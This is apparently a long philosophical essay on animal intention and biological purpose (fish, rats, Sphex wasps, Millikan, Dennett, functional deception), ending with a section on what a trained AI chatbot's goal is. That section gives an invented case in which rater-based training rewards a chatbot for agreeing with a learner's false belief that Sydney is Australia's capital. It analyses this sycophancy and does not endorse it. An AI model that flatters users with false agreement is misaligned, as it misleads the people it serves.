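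This slow change could come from a fading habit or from a fish keeping track of how likely each feeder was to deliver. An invented example shows how alike the two can look. Suppose a catch is worth 10 units to a hungry fish, each strike takes 0.5 units of effort, and one strike in ten has caught something. A habitual fish has stored only the average worth of a strike, which is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. An outcome-guided fish has stored the chance of a catch, 0.1, and combines it with how much a meal is worth to it now. Each fish strikes if the worth it assigns to a strike is above zero. After each strike, it moves its stored number a tenth of the way toward the result.

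Now suppose only tinsel comes along. Each empty strike is worth −0.5, so the habitual fish's number falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.31, and drops below zero after the seventh strike, when the fish stops. The outcome-guided fish's estimate of the chance of a catch falls from 0.1 to 0.09, then to 0.081, and is about 0.048 after the seventh strike. With a catch worth 10, its expected gain is now less than the 0.5 it loses by striking, so it also stops after seven strikes.

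The two fish behave differently if they first eat so much that another catch would be worth only 2. For the outcome-guided fish, a strike is then worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it doesn't strike. The habitual fish still has a stored value of 0.5, so it strikes at the tinsel seven times before it stops. Feeding the fish beforehand therefore distinguishes them, which counting empty strikes alone could not do.

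An animal that has just eaten a real meal may work less because a full stomach makes it sluggish in general. Outcome devaluation deals with this by making one particular reward unattractive and checking whether the animal stops working for it without new training. In an experiment published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson gave rats two kinds of food, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got for nothing. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. In the test, the lever delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing now led to something nasty. Rats that had been made ill after the earned food pressed less than those made ill after the free food. General sickness or loss of appetite would have affected both groups, so the rats must have connected pressing with the particular food it produced.

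Adams found a year later that practice can remove this sensitivity. Rats that had earned about 100 rewards pressed less once the food became unpleasant, but rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing. An act that begins as a way of getting something can therefore become a habit. An old fish that has lunged at glints thousands of times might be a worse test subject than a young one, even if it once lunged in order to eat.

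One could adapt the design for fish. A fish would learn to pull a string for shrimp and push a paddle for worms, then eat its fill of shrimp. With both devices disconnected, an outcome-guided fish should push the paddle more than it pulls the string, starting in the first minutes.

### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used experiments of this sort to set out when an animal's action is intentional. Their desire criterion requires the action to depend on how much the animal wants the outcome, so the action should change when the outcome gains or loses value. Their belief criterion requires the action to depend on whether the animal believes it will bring about the outcome, so the action should change when it stops working. Hurley explains in *Making sense of animals* that the desire and the belief must also combine rationally to produce the intention to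 act.

Approaching food can fail the belief criterion, even though it looks like a very clear case of acting to get food. Experimenters test it by making food available only if the animal does *not* approach the place where food usually appears. Hurley reports that rats keep approaching anyway, although they press a lever less when pressing no longer brings food. In a study published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger made a food cup move away from a chick twice as fast as the chick ran towards it, and come closer when the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the cup and hardly ever got to eat.

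An experimenter could run the same test on the fish by giving it food only while it leaves the tinsel alone. If the fish keeps lunging and goes hungry, its lunge fails the belief criterion, even if it lunges more when it is hungrier.

Failing the test may not prove that an animal lacks the belief. A man with a rash may know that scratching makes it worse and scratch anyway. Similarly, a chick might learn that running at the cup drives it away and still be unable to stop itself. The criteria are more convincing as evidence that an action *is* intentional than as evidence that the animal doesn't know what its action does.

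When a rat falls ill after eating sugar, it immediately becomes less likely to approach the place where it usually finds sugar. But it keeps pressing a lever for sugar until it has tasted sugar again and found it unpleasant. The change in approach means that the rat already knew in some sense that sugar had become bad, but this knowledge had not yet affected its pressing. Hurley concludes that the two kinds of behaviour seem to draw on different stores of knowledge. A fish that struck in order to get food might likewise need to have eaten while full before a full stomach made it strike less.

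Robinson and Berridge found an even more surprising sensitivity to value in 2013. Their rats learned that when one lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and they shrank from that lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. Past rewards could not have trained them to do this, because the lever had only ever signalled an unpleasant taste.

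The experiment shows that a cue's value to an animal can change as soon as the state of its body does. It doesn't show that the rats believed that approaching the lever would get them salt, which is what the belief criterion requires. The salt had always arrived whatever they did, so approaching the lever had never been a way of getting it. A hungry fish might likewise find glints attractive without striking at them in order to get food.

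### A new way to pull a string

An animal that wants food, rather than just to repeat a familiar movement, should be willing to get it in other ways. *Innovative behaviour in fish* (Millot, Nilsson and colleagues, 2014) describes three Atlantic cod that did this with laboratory equipment. According to Gizmodo's *Fish Learn To Use Tools, So Let's Rethink the Definition*, 48 of 56 cod learned to release food by pulling a string, usually with their mouths. Each fish had a small tag with a coloured bead fixed in front of its back fin so that the researchers could recognise it on video.

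Each of the three cod first caught its tag on the string by accident. Startled, it shot forwards until the tag came loose, and the feeder released food. Over time the cod learned to drift into position, hook the bead precisely onto the string, swim forwards and turn to free themselves. In one month, one of them worked the feeder 422 times with its tag and 51 times with its mouth. The researchers suggest that using the tag let the fish watch where the food would land and reach it before the others.

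The cod got the same result in a new way, and cod have no natural habit of hooking things with their backs. This is good evidence of flexible learning but weaker evidence that the cod acted with food in mind, because trial and error could explain the change. An accident brought food, the food made the same movement more likely, and small variations that brought food sooner became more frequent. The switch is more impressive because the cod already had a method that worked, but the new one may simply have been more rewarding. The researchers could have tested whether the cod had food in mind by filling them with that food before a session, or by letting the tag pull the string without releasing food.

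Planning would let a fish use a new method before any accident had rewarded it. The fish would need a model of its surroundings, meaning stored knowledge it could use to predict the result of an action it hadn't tried. Hurley describes how such a model might develop from ordinary control of movement. A brain can learn to predict the feedback from a movement so that it doesn't have to wait for the actual feedback. If it can also run those predictions without moving, it can compare several possible actions and choose one. If a new pane of glass separated a planning fish from a minnow in a tank it knew, the fish could turn away from the minnow and swim around the glass by a route it had never used for hunting.

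Some fish may have part of what this requires. *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish* (Aellen, Burkart and Bshary, 2022) lists cognitive maps among the abilities researchers have reported in fish, along with generalised rules and transitive inference (working out that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C). But a map used for finding the way home might not help a fish catch food, so one would still have to test the fish with the glass.

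Reflection on one's own ends goes further than planning. A man on a diet may want a slice of cake, wish he didn't, and cross the street to avoid a bakery. A fish doing something similar would have to notice its fondness for glints, judge that this was doing it no good, and try to resist or avoid them. It is hard to imagine what would show this in an animal that can't talk, since a fish that kept away from tinsel could have learned to do so by association. But an intention doesn't require such reflection, since people intend to make breakfast without asking themselves whether it is worth wanting.

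### Five fish at the same strip

Suppose five fish strike at the tinsel in the same way the first time. The first has a fixed response, the second learns by association, the third has a habit, the fourth is guided by the value of the outcome, and the fifth can plan. The table shows what each fish should do in four situations. In the first situation, no prey appears among the tinsel. In the second, the fish has just eaten plenty of its usual prey. In the third, a pane of glass with a way round it stands between the fish and the tinsel. In the fourth, the fish has learned to see the difference between tinsel and prey and has had some experience of both.

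| Fish | Repeated empty strikes | A full meal | Glass in the way | Able to tell tinsel from prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Keeps striking | Keeps striking, unless fullness dulls the response | Bumps against the glass | Strikes at both if both have the triggering features |
| Association | Gradually loses interest in glints | Approaches less at once | Presses towards the glint and gets round only by luck | Approaches prey and ignores tinsel |
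| Habit | Gradually stops | Keeps striking at first | Repeats the old lunge, and learns a way round only if luck rewards it | Its habit of striking at tinsel fades slowly, and it still strikes at prey |
| Outcome-guided | Stops when a catch has become too unlikely to be worth the effort | Strikes less, once it has learned what food is worth when it is full | Gives up the lunge and tries other movements that have brought food | Soon leaves the tinsel, unless it likes biting for its own sake |
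| Planning | Stops, and may search elsewhere | Strikes less, and may do something else | Swims round at the first attempt if it knows the layout | Leaves the tinsel, or waits beside it if tinsel attracts minnows |

A fish that only habituates would behave like the fish with the fixed response, except that its strikes would fade and then return when the tinsel changed. A fish that could reflect on its goals would behave like the fish that plans, unless it disapproved of something it wanted.

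Repeated empty strikes are the least informative test, since four of the five fish eventually stop and differ mainly in how fast. The full-meal test separates the habitual fish from the outcome-guided one, but not from the fixed one. The glass test distinguishes the planner, although a fish that had met glass before might swim around it out of habit. No single test identifies all five fish, so an experimenter would have to combine several.

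The last column also helps show whether the fish is making a mistake. If a fish with a fixed response bites tinsel that it can tell from prey, we learn very little about what it wants. If an outcome-guided fish does the same when it isn't short of food and has learned that this strip never feeds it, it is probably biting the tinsel because it likes to, not by mistake.

### The wasp and the cricket

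Writers on minds and machines, including Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, have often used the *Sphex* wasp to illustrate behaviour that looks intelligent until somebody interferes with it. A female paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never took it straight in.

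The observation comes from the nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also tried the same trick on wasps from another colony. After two or three rounds, some of them dragged the cricket straight in. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote through decades of retelling and found that writers kept repeating the forty inspections and leaving out the wasps that changed their behavior. They had taken the story from one another more often than from Fabre.

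Even the stubborn wasps may have been less foolish than they look. A cricket that has moved is a sign that something is going on outside the burrow, and another look inside takes very little effort. If a wasp changed her behavior after three rounds, that wouldn't prove she had a plan, since habituation could produce the same change.

In the 2012 study of cod with two feeders, one fish made 66% of its pulls on the emptied feeder during the second fortnight, mostly on two very active days. Someone who filmed only those days could easily have concluded that the fish could not learn, creating another *Sphex* story. But the fish later switched feeders, and after that only 30% of its pulls were on the empty one. The most active cod in another tank took only a day to switch. An average for the species would hide these differences, as would a description of a single fish.

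Selective stories can also make animals look cleverer than they are. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) discusses examples of animal behaviour that seemed to the ethologist Donald Griffin to involve conscious thought. One was the caddis fly larva, which builds a case from pieces of leaf. If someone cuts the front of the case straight, the larva clips new pieces in unusual shapes to restore the staggered edge. This flexibility impressed Griffin, but Heyes objects that neither he nor Dennett gives adequate guidance on which behaviour does *not* deserve a description in terms of beliefs and intentions. She adds that people readily see intentions in films of moving triangles and circles. Whether a story makes a fish look clever or stupid, we need to ask what the fish would have done if events had gone differently.

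### One ladder or several abilities?

The steps look like a ladder, with each fish able to do everything the one below it can and more. Sims defends a similar view in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, using "intentionality" in the philosophers' sense of being about something. Sims measures its degree by how far into the future an organism's representations can reach and guide its behaviour. The weakest forms are the processes by which even simple organisms anticipate conditions they must seek or avoid to stay alive. The strongest is conceptual thought, which a person can use even when the things it is about are absent.

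Sims wants to show that cognition in bacteria and in people can be studied as one subject. A continuum suits that purpose, but it is less helpful for telling whether a fish intends to eat. A rat approaching the food tray and a rat pressing a lever may both be a few seconds from the same pellet, so their behaviour reaches about equally far into the future. Yet only the pressing changes when it stops producing food. Looking further ahead helps with planning, but it doesn't by itself connect an action with its result.

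The experiments on rats count against ranking behaviors on a single scale. When the food's value changes, rats change how they approach it at once, but they don't change their lever pressing until they have tasted the food again. Yet pressing is sensitive to whether it works, while approach is not. Each behavior is more flexible than the other in one way, so neither ranks higher. With practice, an action that was once sensitive to its outcome can also lose that sensitivity, even though the animal has lost none of its abilities.

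Hurley's own account allows for this. She holds that an animal acts intentionally when it can separate its means from its ends and recombine them. It can pursue one end in several ways, use one movement for several ends, and "try, err, and try again". She thinks that this requires much less than human thought does, and that an animal may manage it only in certain areas of its life, which she calls islands of practical rationality. As a possible case, she describes a monkey that can infer that A outranks C after seeing A dominate B and B dominate C, but can't make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit.

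There is some evidence that abilities in fish are partly independent of one another. Aellen and colleagues looked for general intelligence in one fish species, which would make individuals that do well on one task tend to do well on others, and found no evidence of it. So a fish might navigate a reef with a map and still strike at glints by reflex, or work a feeder to get food but flee from shadows without a goal. We would then have to test whether the strike itself is intentional, rather than decide whether the fish is an intentional agent and apply the answer to everything it does.

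For Hurley, a flexible strike would not be enough. A thermostat uses different means to reach one temperature, but its behaviour does not settle whether it has pursued that target badly or some other target well. She thinks an animal can make a mistake only if its surroundings and history also give its behaviour a function. On this view, the strike at tinsel is a poor way of getting food, rather than a good way of biting tinsel, partly because of what strikes did for the fish's ancestors. She admits she has no decisive argument for this. The planning fish casts doubt on this view. If the fish leaves the tinsel as soon as it can recognise it, swims round the glass to reach a minnow and stops hunting when it is full, its own behaviour already suggests that its goal is food rather than biting.

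## Whether biological purposes and intentions are one kind of thing

A fish that swims round a pane of glass to reach a minnow seems to have a purpose of its own, and the meals its ancestors caught also give its strike a purpose. Millikan argues in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) that both are purposes in the same sense and that no interesting theoretical line separates them, although many people would call the second a purpose only in a manner of speaking, because nobody had it in mind. According to a review by Raiskums (2005), the book opens with a person who is trying not to blink. The person means to keep the eye open, while the reflex has the purpose of closing it.

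If she is right, an intention is a sophisticated biological purpose. Otherwise, we could fully understand what the fish's strike is for without learning anything about what an intention is.

### The case for a single kind

Millikan's argument has roughly four steps.

1. A thing's purpose is whatever some process of selection produced or kept it for doing.
2. Inborn reflexes, learned habits and conscious intentions all come from selection of some kind.
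3. The purpose that an intention gets in this way is to bring about the very thing the person intends.
4. Therefore, reflexes, habits and intentions have purposes in the same sense.

Habits are a harder case than reflexes. Millikan imagines someone smiling at her whenever she blinks, until she blinks more often. Her blinking now has the purpose of producing smiles, because the smiles made it more frequent. But she doesn't think of smiles when she blinks, even unconsciously.

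Intentions are harder to explain, because a person can intend something that nobody has ever intended before. Millikan's idea of derived functions helps explain how this is possible. In her example, the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the purpose of making the animal brown on a brown surface and green on a green one. Similarly, selection could have given people a general ability to make and carry out plans, and a person's thoughts would then determine what each plan is for. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, compares such general abilities to a camera, whose purpose isn't to take any particular picture.

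Millikan accepts that intentions are special. An intention represents its purpose, whereas a reflex has a purpose without representing it. Human thought can also separate descriptions from commands, which pushmi-pullyu signals combine, and people can think that something is *not* so. A honeybee's dance can show other bees where there is nectar, but bees have no dance to show that a meadow has none. Without negation, an animal could never notice a contradiction in its own thinking. For Millikan, though, these features distinguish intentions from other purposes just as flight distinguishes bats from other mammals.

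### When purposes conflict

When a man putting drops in his eye blinks against his will, his purpose conflicts with his eyelid's. The two could still be the same kind of purpose, since biological functions also conflict with one another. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, mentions the peacock's tail, which biologists generally take to be an awkward compromise between helping the bird fly and attracting a mate. Intentions can also conflict with one another, as when someone means to finish a novel tonight and also to get to bed early.

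The blink example still shows an asymmetry between the man and his reflex. He fails at what he is trying to do if he blinks, but if he holds his eye open and some grit gets in, only his reflex has failed. Millikan holds that the purposes of a whole person consist only of the purposes of the person's parts and the ways they are designed to work together. She could say that the man's planning counts as his own because its job is to direct the whole body, while the reflex protects one eye. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the distinction between a person and a part fairly interesting after all.

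Contraception is a better test of the claim that an intention gets its purpose from selection. Sexual desire spread partly because it led to offspring, and a couple who use contraception because they never want children are deliberately preventing that result. But selection also produced their ability to plan, presumably because good planners left more descendants. If their plan got its purpose from that selection, its purpose would be to produce descendants, which is absurd because they plan to have none.

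Millikan can avoid the absurdity by separating the plan's particular job from the benefits that planning brought in the past. The skin of a chameleon on a green cloth still has the job of turning green, even if the keeper has decided to get rid of any chameleon that does so. The couple's plan likewise has the job of preventing a pregnancy, whatever effect this has on passing on their genes. But the plan has that job largely because of its content, since the evolutionary history of planning would have been exactly the same if the couple had been trying for a baby.

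The third conflict arises when people eat sweets even though food is plentiful. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* warns against confusing the cause of a thing, its shape, its consequences and what it means to someone. A designer makes a screwdriver to turn screws, a murderer buys it as a weapon, and a child who finds it uses it as a chisel. Of the four, only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. The cause of our taste for sugar is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Its shape is a sensor connected to circuits that make us want more of what we have just eaten. Its consequences today may include getting fat and having fewer children. The person eating chocolate decides what eating it means.

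On this view, organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and don't pursue fitness. Someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would never eat a biscuit unless she was starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's explanation that natural selection can't "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust that individual's behaviour to suit. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, an overfed person who was short of vitamins might start to find lettuce delicious.

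None of this refutes Millikan, who claims that the taste for sugar has a function, not that the eater is pursuing fitness. But it does challenge her first step, because the essay treats the screwdriver's purpose as something in its designer's mind, and no such mind was behind the taste for sugar. Millikan would answer that selection can do what a designer does, because it too makes a thing exist because of one of its effects. Both sides accept the same history, so they seem to disagree mainly about what should be called a purpose.

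The lecture notes also support Millikan by observing that people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sugar go on liking it just as much. Being aware of a purpose doesn't change it, so awareness can't be what makes a purpose genuine. But the same observation can also be used against Millikan. A woman who learns what her taste for sugar is for, and carries on eating as before, was evidently not eating for that reason. If she learned that the chocolate she was eating was soap, she would stop at once. Her intentions, unlike the function of her taste buds, affect how she responds to learning what she is doing.

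### Purposeful now, or because of the past?

Biologists often distinguish two ways of explaining what an animal does. A proximate explanation is an account of how the behaviour comes about in the individual, and an ultimate explanation is an account of why selection favoured it. A songbird flies south in autumn because the shorter days change its hormones, and also because, in its ancestors' time, birds that stayed behind were more likely to starve.

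The philosopher Subrena Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, uses this distinction against Millikan. She finds it plausible that both intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have proper functions, but she denies that intentions are purposeful *only* because of those functions. In her view, an agent's intentions are proximately purposeful and the underlying mechanisms are ultimately purposeful, so the agent's purposes don't reduce to the mechanisms' purposes, even if we accept Millikan's account of derived functions.

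This fits the couple who want no children. To understand why they are using contraception, we need to know what they want and what they think will happen without it. The history of how humans became able to plan explains why there are planners, but not what makes this plan the couple's own.

Smith's distinction isn't enough by itself, though, because nearly everything an animal does has a proximate explanation. The songbird's hormones are a proximate cause of its flight to Africa, but they aren't an intention to go there. For an intention to be purposeful now, and not just a cause, something about it must set a standard that the action can meet or miss. The obvious candidate is what the intention represents. The couple's plan represents their not having a baby, so a pregnancy would be a failure.

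Millikan can then ask how the plan came to represent anything, and her answer is selection and the learning that selection made possible. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a state can represent an end without such a history. If so, Smith has found a source of purpose that Millikan's theory leaves out. Otherwise, present purposes still depend on past ones, although it may remain useful to explain them separately.

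Another objection is that the purposes identified by evolutionary theories belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues this in *Whose purposes?* and concludes that such theories can't give a satisfactory account of intentional agency. For example, a couple who choose not to have children haven't failed at anything, even though their lineage would die out if all its members did the same. Millikan's best answer is probably the imprinted duckling, whose memory of its mother seems to have a purpose that belongs to the duckling itself. A critic could still say that the only real purpose here is the inherited one, which belongs to the lineage.

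### Dennett and the exact content of a purpose

Millikan and Smith both write as if there is usually a definite answer to what a purpose is. Daniel Dennett doubts this, both for people and for evolution. A man who leaves the house with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sun and want shade. If we change our account of what someone believes, we can often keep our predictions the same by changing our account of what he wants. W. V. Quine had argued that translation is indeterminate for a similar reason, since one can reinterpret many words at once and still fit everything the speakers do.

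In Dennett's terms, we take the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the design stance when we predict that it will do what it was designed to do, as we expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke. On Millikan's reading, Dennett thinks the intentional stance is the more basic of the two, because we work out what an eye or a wing is for much as we work out what a person is trying to do, by asking what would make sense. That always leaves some freedom in how we interpret its purpose. Dennett wouldn't expect evolutionary history to settle whether selection favoured a taste for sugar, for energy or for ripe fruit. He thinks there may also be no fact about exactly what a person believes or wants, at least when the person is confused or self-deceived.

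One of Dennett's examples comes from a puzzle by Saul Kripke. Pierre, a Frenchman, has heard that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to a shabby part of London and decides that London is not pretty, never realising that it is the same city. Dennett compares asking whether Pierre believes that London is pretty to asking whether the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull are different species, a question biologists don't feel they need to settle.

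Millikan replies that the design stance has to come first. The marks on the one visible corner of a sheet of paper might look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, but you would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are a reason to expect more only if the animal is built to act sensibly. Good design needn't produce rationality. Tortoises have survived for a very long time with a shell and a few simple tricks, and crocodiles with tiny brains.

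She also argues that the umbrella problem can't arise for evolution. Evolution has no beliefs, so we can't reinterpret its beliefs to suit a new account of its desires. We may not know what selection favoured in the distant past, but our ignorance doesn't make the history indefinite.

Millikan admits that some purposes are unclear. If selection favours a sense organ that carries two slightly different kinds of information, what the organ represents will be ambiguous. A frog's snap succeeds because it catches a fly, because it catches food, and because it catches certain proteins, and she sees no principled way to choose among these descriptions. Confusion can also leave someone with two thoughts of one city, as Pierre has of London, or with one thought of two people, as when someone mixes up twins. But she thinks such problems are local, so Pierre's confusion about London doesn't make it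 unclear what he believes about bread.

Millikan's argument about evolution seems right, but it is less conclusive about people because they, unlike evolution, have beliefs and desires, and we can reinterpret both at once. She answers that selection shaped our reasoning to work in definite ways, as it shaped our digestion, so each state has a fairly definite job. But a mechanism can work in a definite way even if there is no exact answer to what its states are about, as her own example of the frog shows.

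The two often agree about particular cases. Neither thinks, for example, that there is a neat description of what Pierre believes. They disagree more clearly about the man with the umbrella. Millikan thinks the functions of the states in his head could determine whether he expects rain, even if his behavior never shows it.

### Misleading without meaning to

Deception is a good case for testing whether a function can ever substitute for an intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. Biologists call this deception without supposing that the firefly has any thoughts about what the male believes.

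The usual definition of human deception requires such thoughts, because the deceiver must intend someone to acquire a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception* that a definition without this intention counts honest mistakes as deception, while one that includes it excludes the firefly.

Biologists often respond by requiring that the deceiver benefit and the victim lose out. Artiga and Paternotte object that human lies can help or hurt either party, in any combination. They cite an experiment in which some people told a lie that left them slightly worse off and someone else much better off. They propose instead that something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping information from them, and succeeds. The firefly's false flash is deceptive because it spread by misleading males. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator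 and gives an alarm call also misleads its group, but it isn't deceiving them, because alarm calls spread by conveying accurate information.

Artiga and Paternotte leave open what misinformation is. One candidate is a measure by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which compares the probability of a situation *q* given a signal *m* with its probability beforehand:

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [*P*(*q* given *m*) / *P*(*q*)]

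Suppose there is a 5% chance that a *Photinus* female is waiting in a certain patch of grass, and that the chance rises to 80% when her kind of flash comes from there. The flash then carries log₂ (0.80/0.05) = 4 bits of information that a mate is there. If a *Photuris* produced the flash, the flash counts as misinformation because it raised the probability of something false.

Defenders of the functional approach have extended it to people who mislead others without meaning to. In Renaissance Italy, some women used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils, which Italians thought beautiful. Recent research suggests that people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually attractive, and that men are drawn to large pupils in women. If men are drawn to large pupils because they suggest interest, the belladonna worked by giving a false impression of interest, though the women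 had no way of knowing this. They would then have been deceptive on a functional definition, but not deceitful, if that word is kept for people who intend to mislead. But if large pupils appealed to men without suggesting anything to them, the belladonna misled nobody.

There are still good reasons to require intent. A new lie that is told only once has no history of similar lies to give it a function. Intention also matters for blame. We would resent a friend who lied to us about her age, but not one whose make-up happened to make her look younger.

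Artiga and Paternotte can account for the new lie because they hold that an intention can give something a function. A screwdriver that nobody has used is still for turning screws, because its maker intended it for that. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his denial had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to produce one. This keeps the definition intact, but the function here comes from the intention and so doesn't replace it. To support Millikan's view that purposes and intentions are one kind of thing, one would have to add that Clinton's intention got its own purpose from selection, which brings back her dispute with Smith. A definition of deception also needn't tell us whom to blame, since we can keep the word "deceitful" for the cases where blame is due.

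Requiring deception to be intentional also makes self-deception puzzling. A man who intentionally deceived himself about his drinking would have to try to believe something he already thought was false, and it is hard to see how he could succeed while he knew what he was doing. If deception needs only a function, a habit of avoiding unwelcome evidence might be enough for him to deceive himself.

The functional definition is least helpful when we want to know what an animal has in mind. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. He may have wanted Nikkie to think he was badly hurt, or he may have picked up a habit because Nikkie left him alone when he limped. Artiga and Paternotte see an advantage in having one definition that covers both possibilities, and it is an advantage for comparing species.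 But to find out which is true of Yeroen, we would have to see whether he stopped limping once it no longer made a difference to Nikkie.

### What this means for the fish

For Millikan, the fish's strike has the purpose of catching prey as literally as a trip to the shop has the purpose of buying milk. She would also say that the fish has an "intentional purpose" if an inner representation guides its strike, and on her theory the strike signal probably counts as such a representation. Having an intentional purpose in this sense requires much less than being committed to an end, so someone who denies that the fish intends to eat may not be contradicting her.

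Millikan's theory also suggests why the fish keeps biting. According to Trakakis's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, she thinks that an animal whose signals all describe and command at once doesn't represent its goals in a way that lets it know when it has reached them. Millikan (1995) suggests that human intentions probably describe and command at once too, but they describe the person's future. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Tuesday can plan around being there, and will notice if she isn't. The fish may have a signal that sends it towards the glint but nothing that represents having caught a meal. If so, it wouldn't register an empty mouth as a failure. The lecture notes explain the *Sphex* wasp's repeated inspections in the same way. That example is shaky because Fabre described more adaptable wasps, but the explanation could still be right about the fish.

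On Smith's distinction, past catches explain why fish of this kind strike at glints, but we have to look at the fish's present states to find out whether it is pursuing anything. Dennett would say that the fish wants food if describing it that way helps us predict what it will do. If "it wants food" and "it wants to bite" predicted its behavior equally well in every situation, he would say there is nothing more to discover about which of the two it wants.

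Whether the tinsel deceives the fish depends on what counts as misinformation. If an angler trails it as a lure, the angler's intention gives it the function of misleading fish. By Skyrms's measure it misinforms them, because a glint makes it more likely that prey is there. But if misinforming the fish requires giving it a false representation, and Neander is right that the strike signal means only "small, bright, moving thing", then the angler has set off a strike without deceiving the fish.

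Much of the disagreement between Millikan and Smith is about words. They could agree on everything that happens when the man blinks at his eye drops and still disagree about whether his reflex and his intention have the same kind of purpose. But there is also a real dispute about what intentions depend on. Millikan's theory implies that an accidental copy of the man, with no history, would intend nothing as it reached for the eye drops. Anyone who thinks present states are enough for intention can say the copy would intend to use them. We can't test this, since no such copy exists.

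On any of these views, it is a question of fact whether the fish has a state that represents a meal and changes what it does when no meal comes. Experiments on learning and planning could help answer that question, but they couldn't settle every disagreement between Millikan and Dennett. Suppose two fish would behave alike in every possible test, but one has an inner state that represents food as its goal, while the other uses an enormous table that pairs each stimulus with a response. Millikan could say that only the first fish wants food, but on Dennett's view, either both fish want food or neither does.

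## What a trained AI system is for

A fish's history of selection and its present states can point to different ends. A trained AI system also has makers and users, so "the system's goal" can mean four things: what the designers wanted, what training selected for, what the people who deploy the system use it to do, or what the system itself represents and pursues.

### One chatbot and four goals

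Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives accurate answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two usual stages of training. Engineers first adjust a network until it predicts the next word of existing texts well. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", for example, it should give "way" a high probability. People or other AI systems then rate its answers, and engineers adjust the network again to make highly rated answers more likely.

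In this invented case, the raters either approve or disapprove of each answer. For 97 questions in 100, they approve of the accurate answer. For the other three, the rater has a false belief and approves only of an answer that agrees with it. A chatbot that always answered accurately would win approval 97 times, and one that always told raters what they wanted to hear would win it 100 times. Training on the 97 questions would reward both chatbots equally, while training on the other three would favour the one that pleased the raters.

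A language school then buys access to the chatbot so learners can practise English conversation. One learner writes that she would love to see Sydney, the capital of Australia. The chatbot agrees in perfect English that the capital is a wonderful city, and she is delighted.

| Meaning of "goal" | In this case | Did the reply achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Accurate answers | No, because the capital is Canberra |
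| What training selected for | Answers that raters approve of | Yes, if the raters would have liked it as much as the learner did |
| What the deployer uses it for | Conversation practice in good English | Yes |
| What the system represents and pursues | Accuracy, approval, something else or nothing | That depends on the system's own states |

The last row raises the same question as the tinsel. If the chatbot was trying to be accurate and had the wrong capital stored, it made a mistake. If it had the right capital stored and agreed in order to please her, it succeeded. If it wasn't pursuing anything, it neither made a mistake nor succeeded.

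The second row is also more complicated than it looks, because a system's features can have different training functions. A feature's training function is the effect for which training kept or strengthened it. A part of the network that recalls capital cities made answers accurate and so won approval, just as a strike catches prey and so feeds the fish. Another part might detect the user's opinion and steer the answer towards it, which won approval without making the answer more accurate. Training may have selected the whole chatbot for approval, but that doesn't settle what each part is for.

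### How gradient descent changes a network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain training through an imaginary program, SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so she is denied a mortgage. SmartCredit is a neural network, made of small units that pass numbers to one another, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, programmers give it millions of old cases and compare its scores with those that human assessors gave. They then change the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many times.

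Gradient descent is the usual way to decide how to change the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If *w* is 2, the output is 4, and the error, measured as the square of the difference, is also 4. The derivative of the error, which is the rate at which it changes as *w* rises, is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising *w* would reduce the error, so gradient descent raises *w* by a small fraction of 8. If that fraction is a twentieth, *w* becomes 2.4, the output 4.8 and the error 1.44. Another step brings *w* to 2.64 and the error to about 0.52. In a large network, the computer does this for every weight at once.

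Nobody decides what any particular unit should do, but the weights end up as they are because of their effect on the error. Cappelen and Dever point out that with different training data, the same network could have learned to guess people's politics or favourite films. So training arguably gives the parts of a network functions, as selection did for the fish's eyes and jaws. These functions needn't match what the bank wants. SmartCredit's training rewarded agreement with human assessors, regardless of whether borrowers repaid. If the assessors were too harsh on some group, SmartCredit did what training selected for when it copied them.

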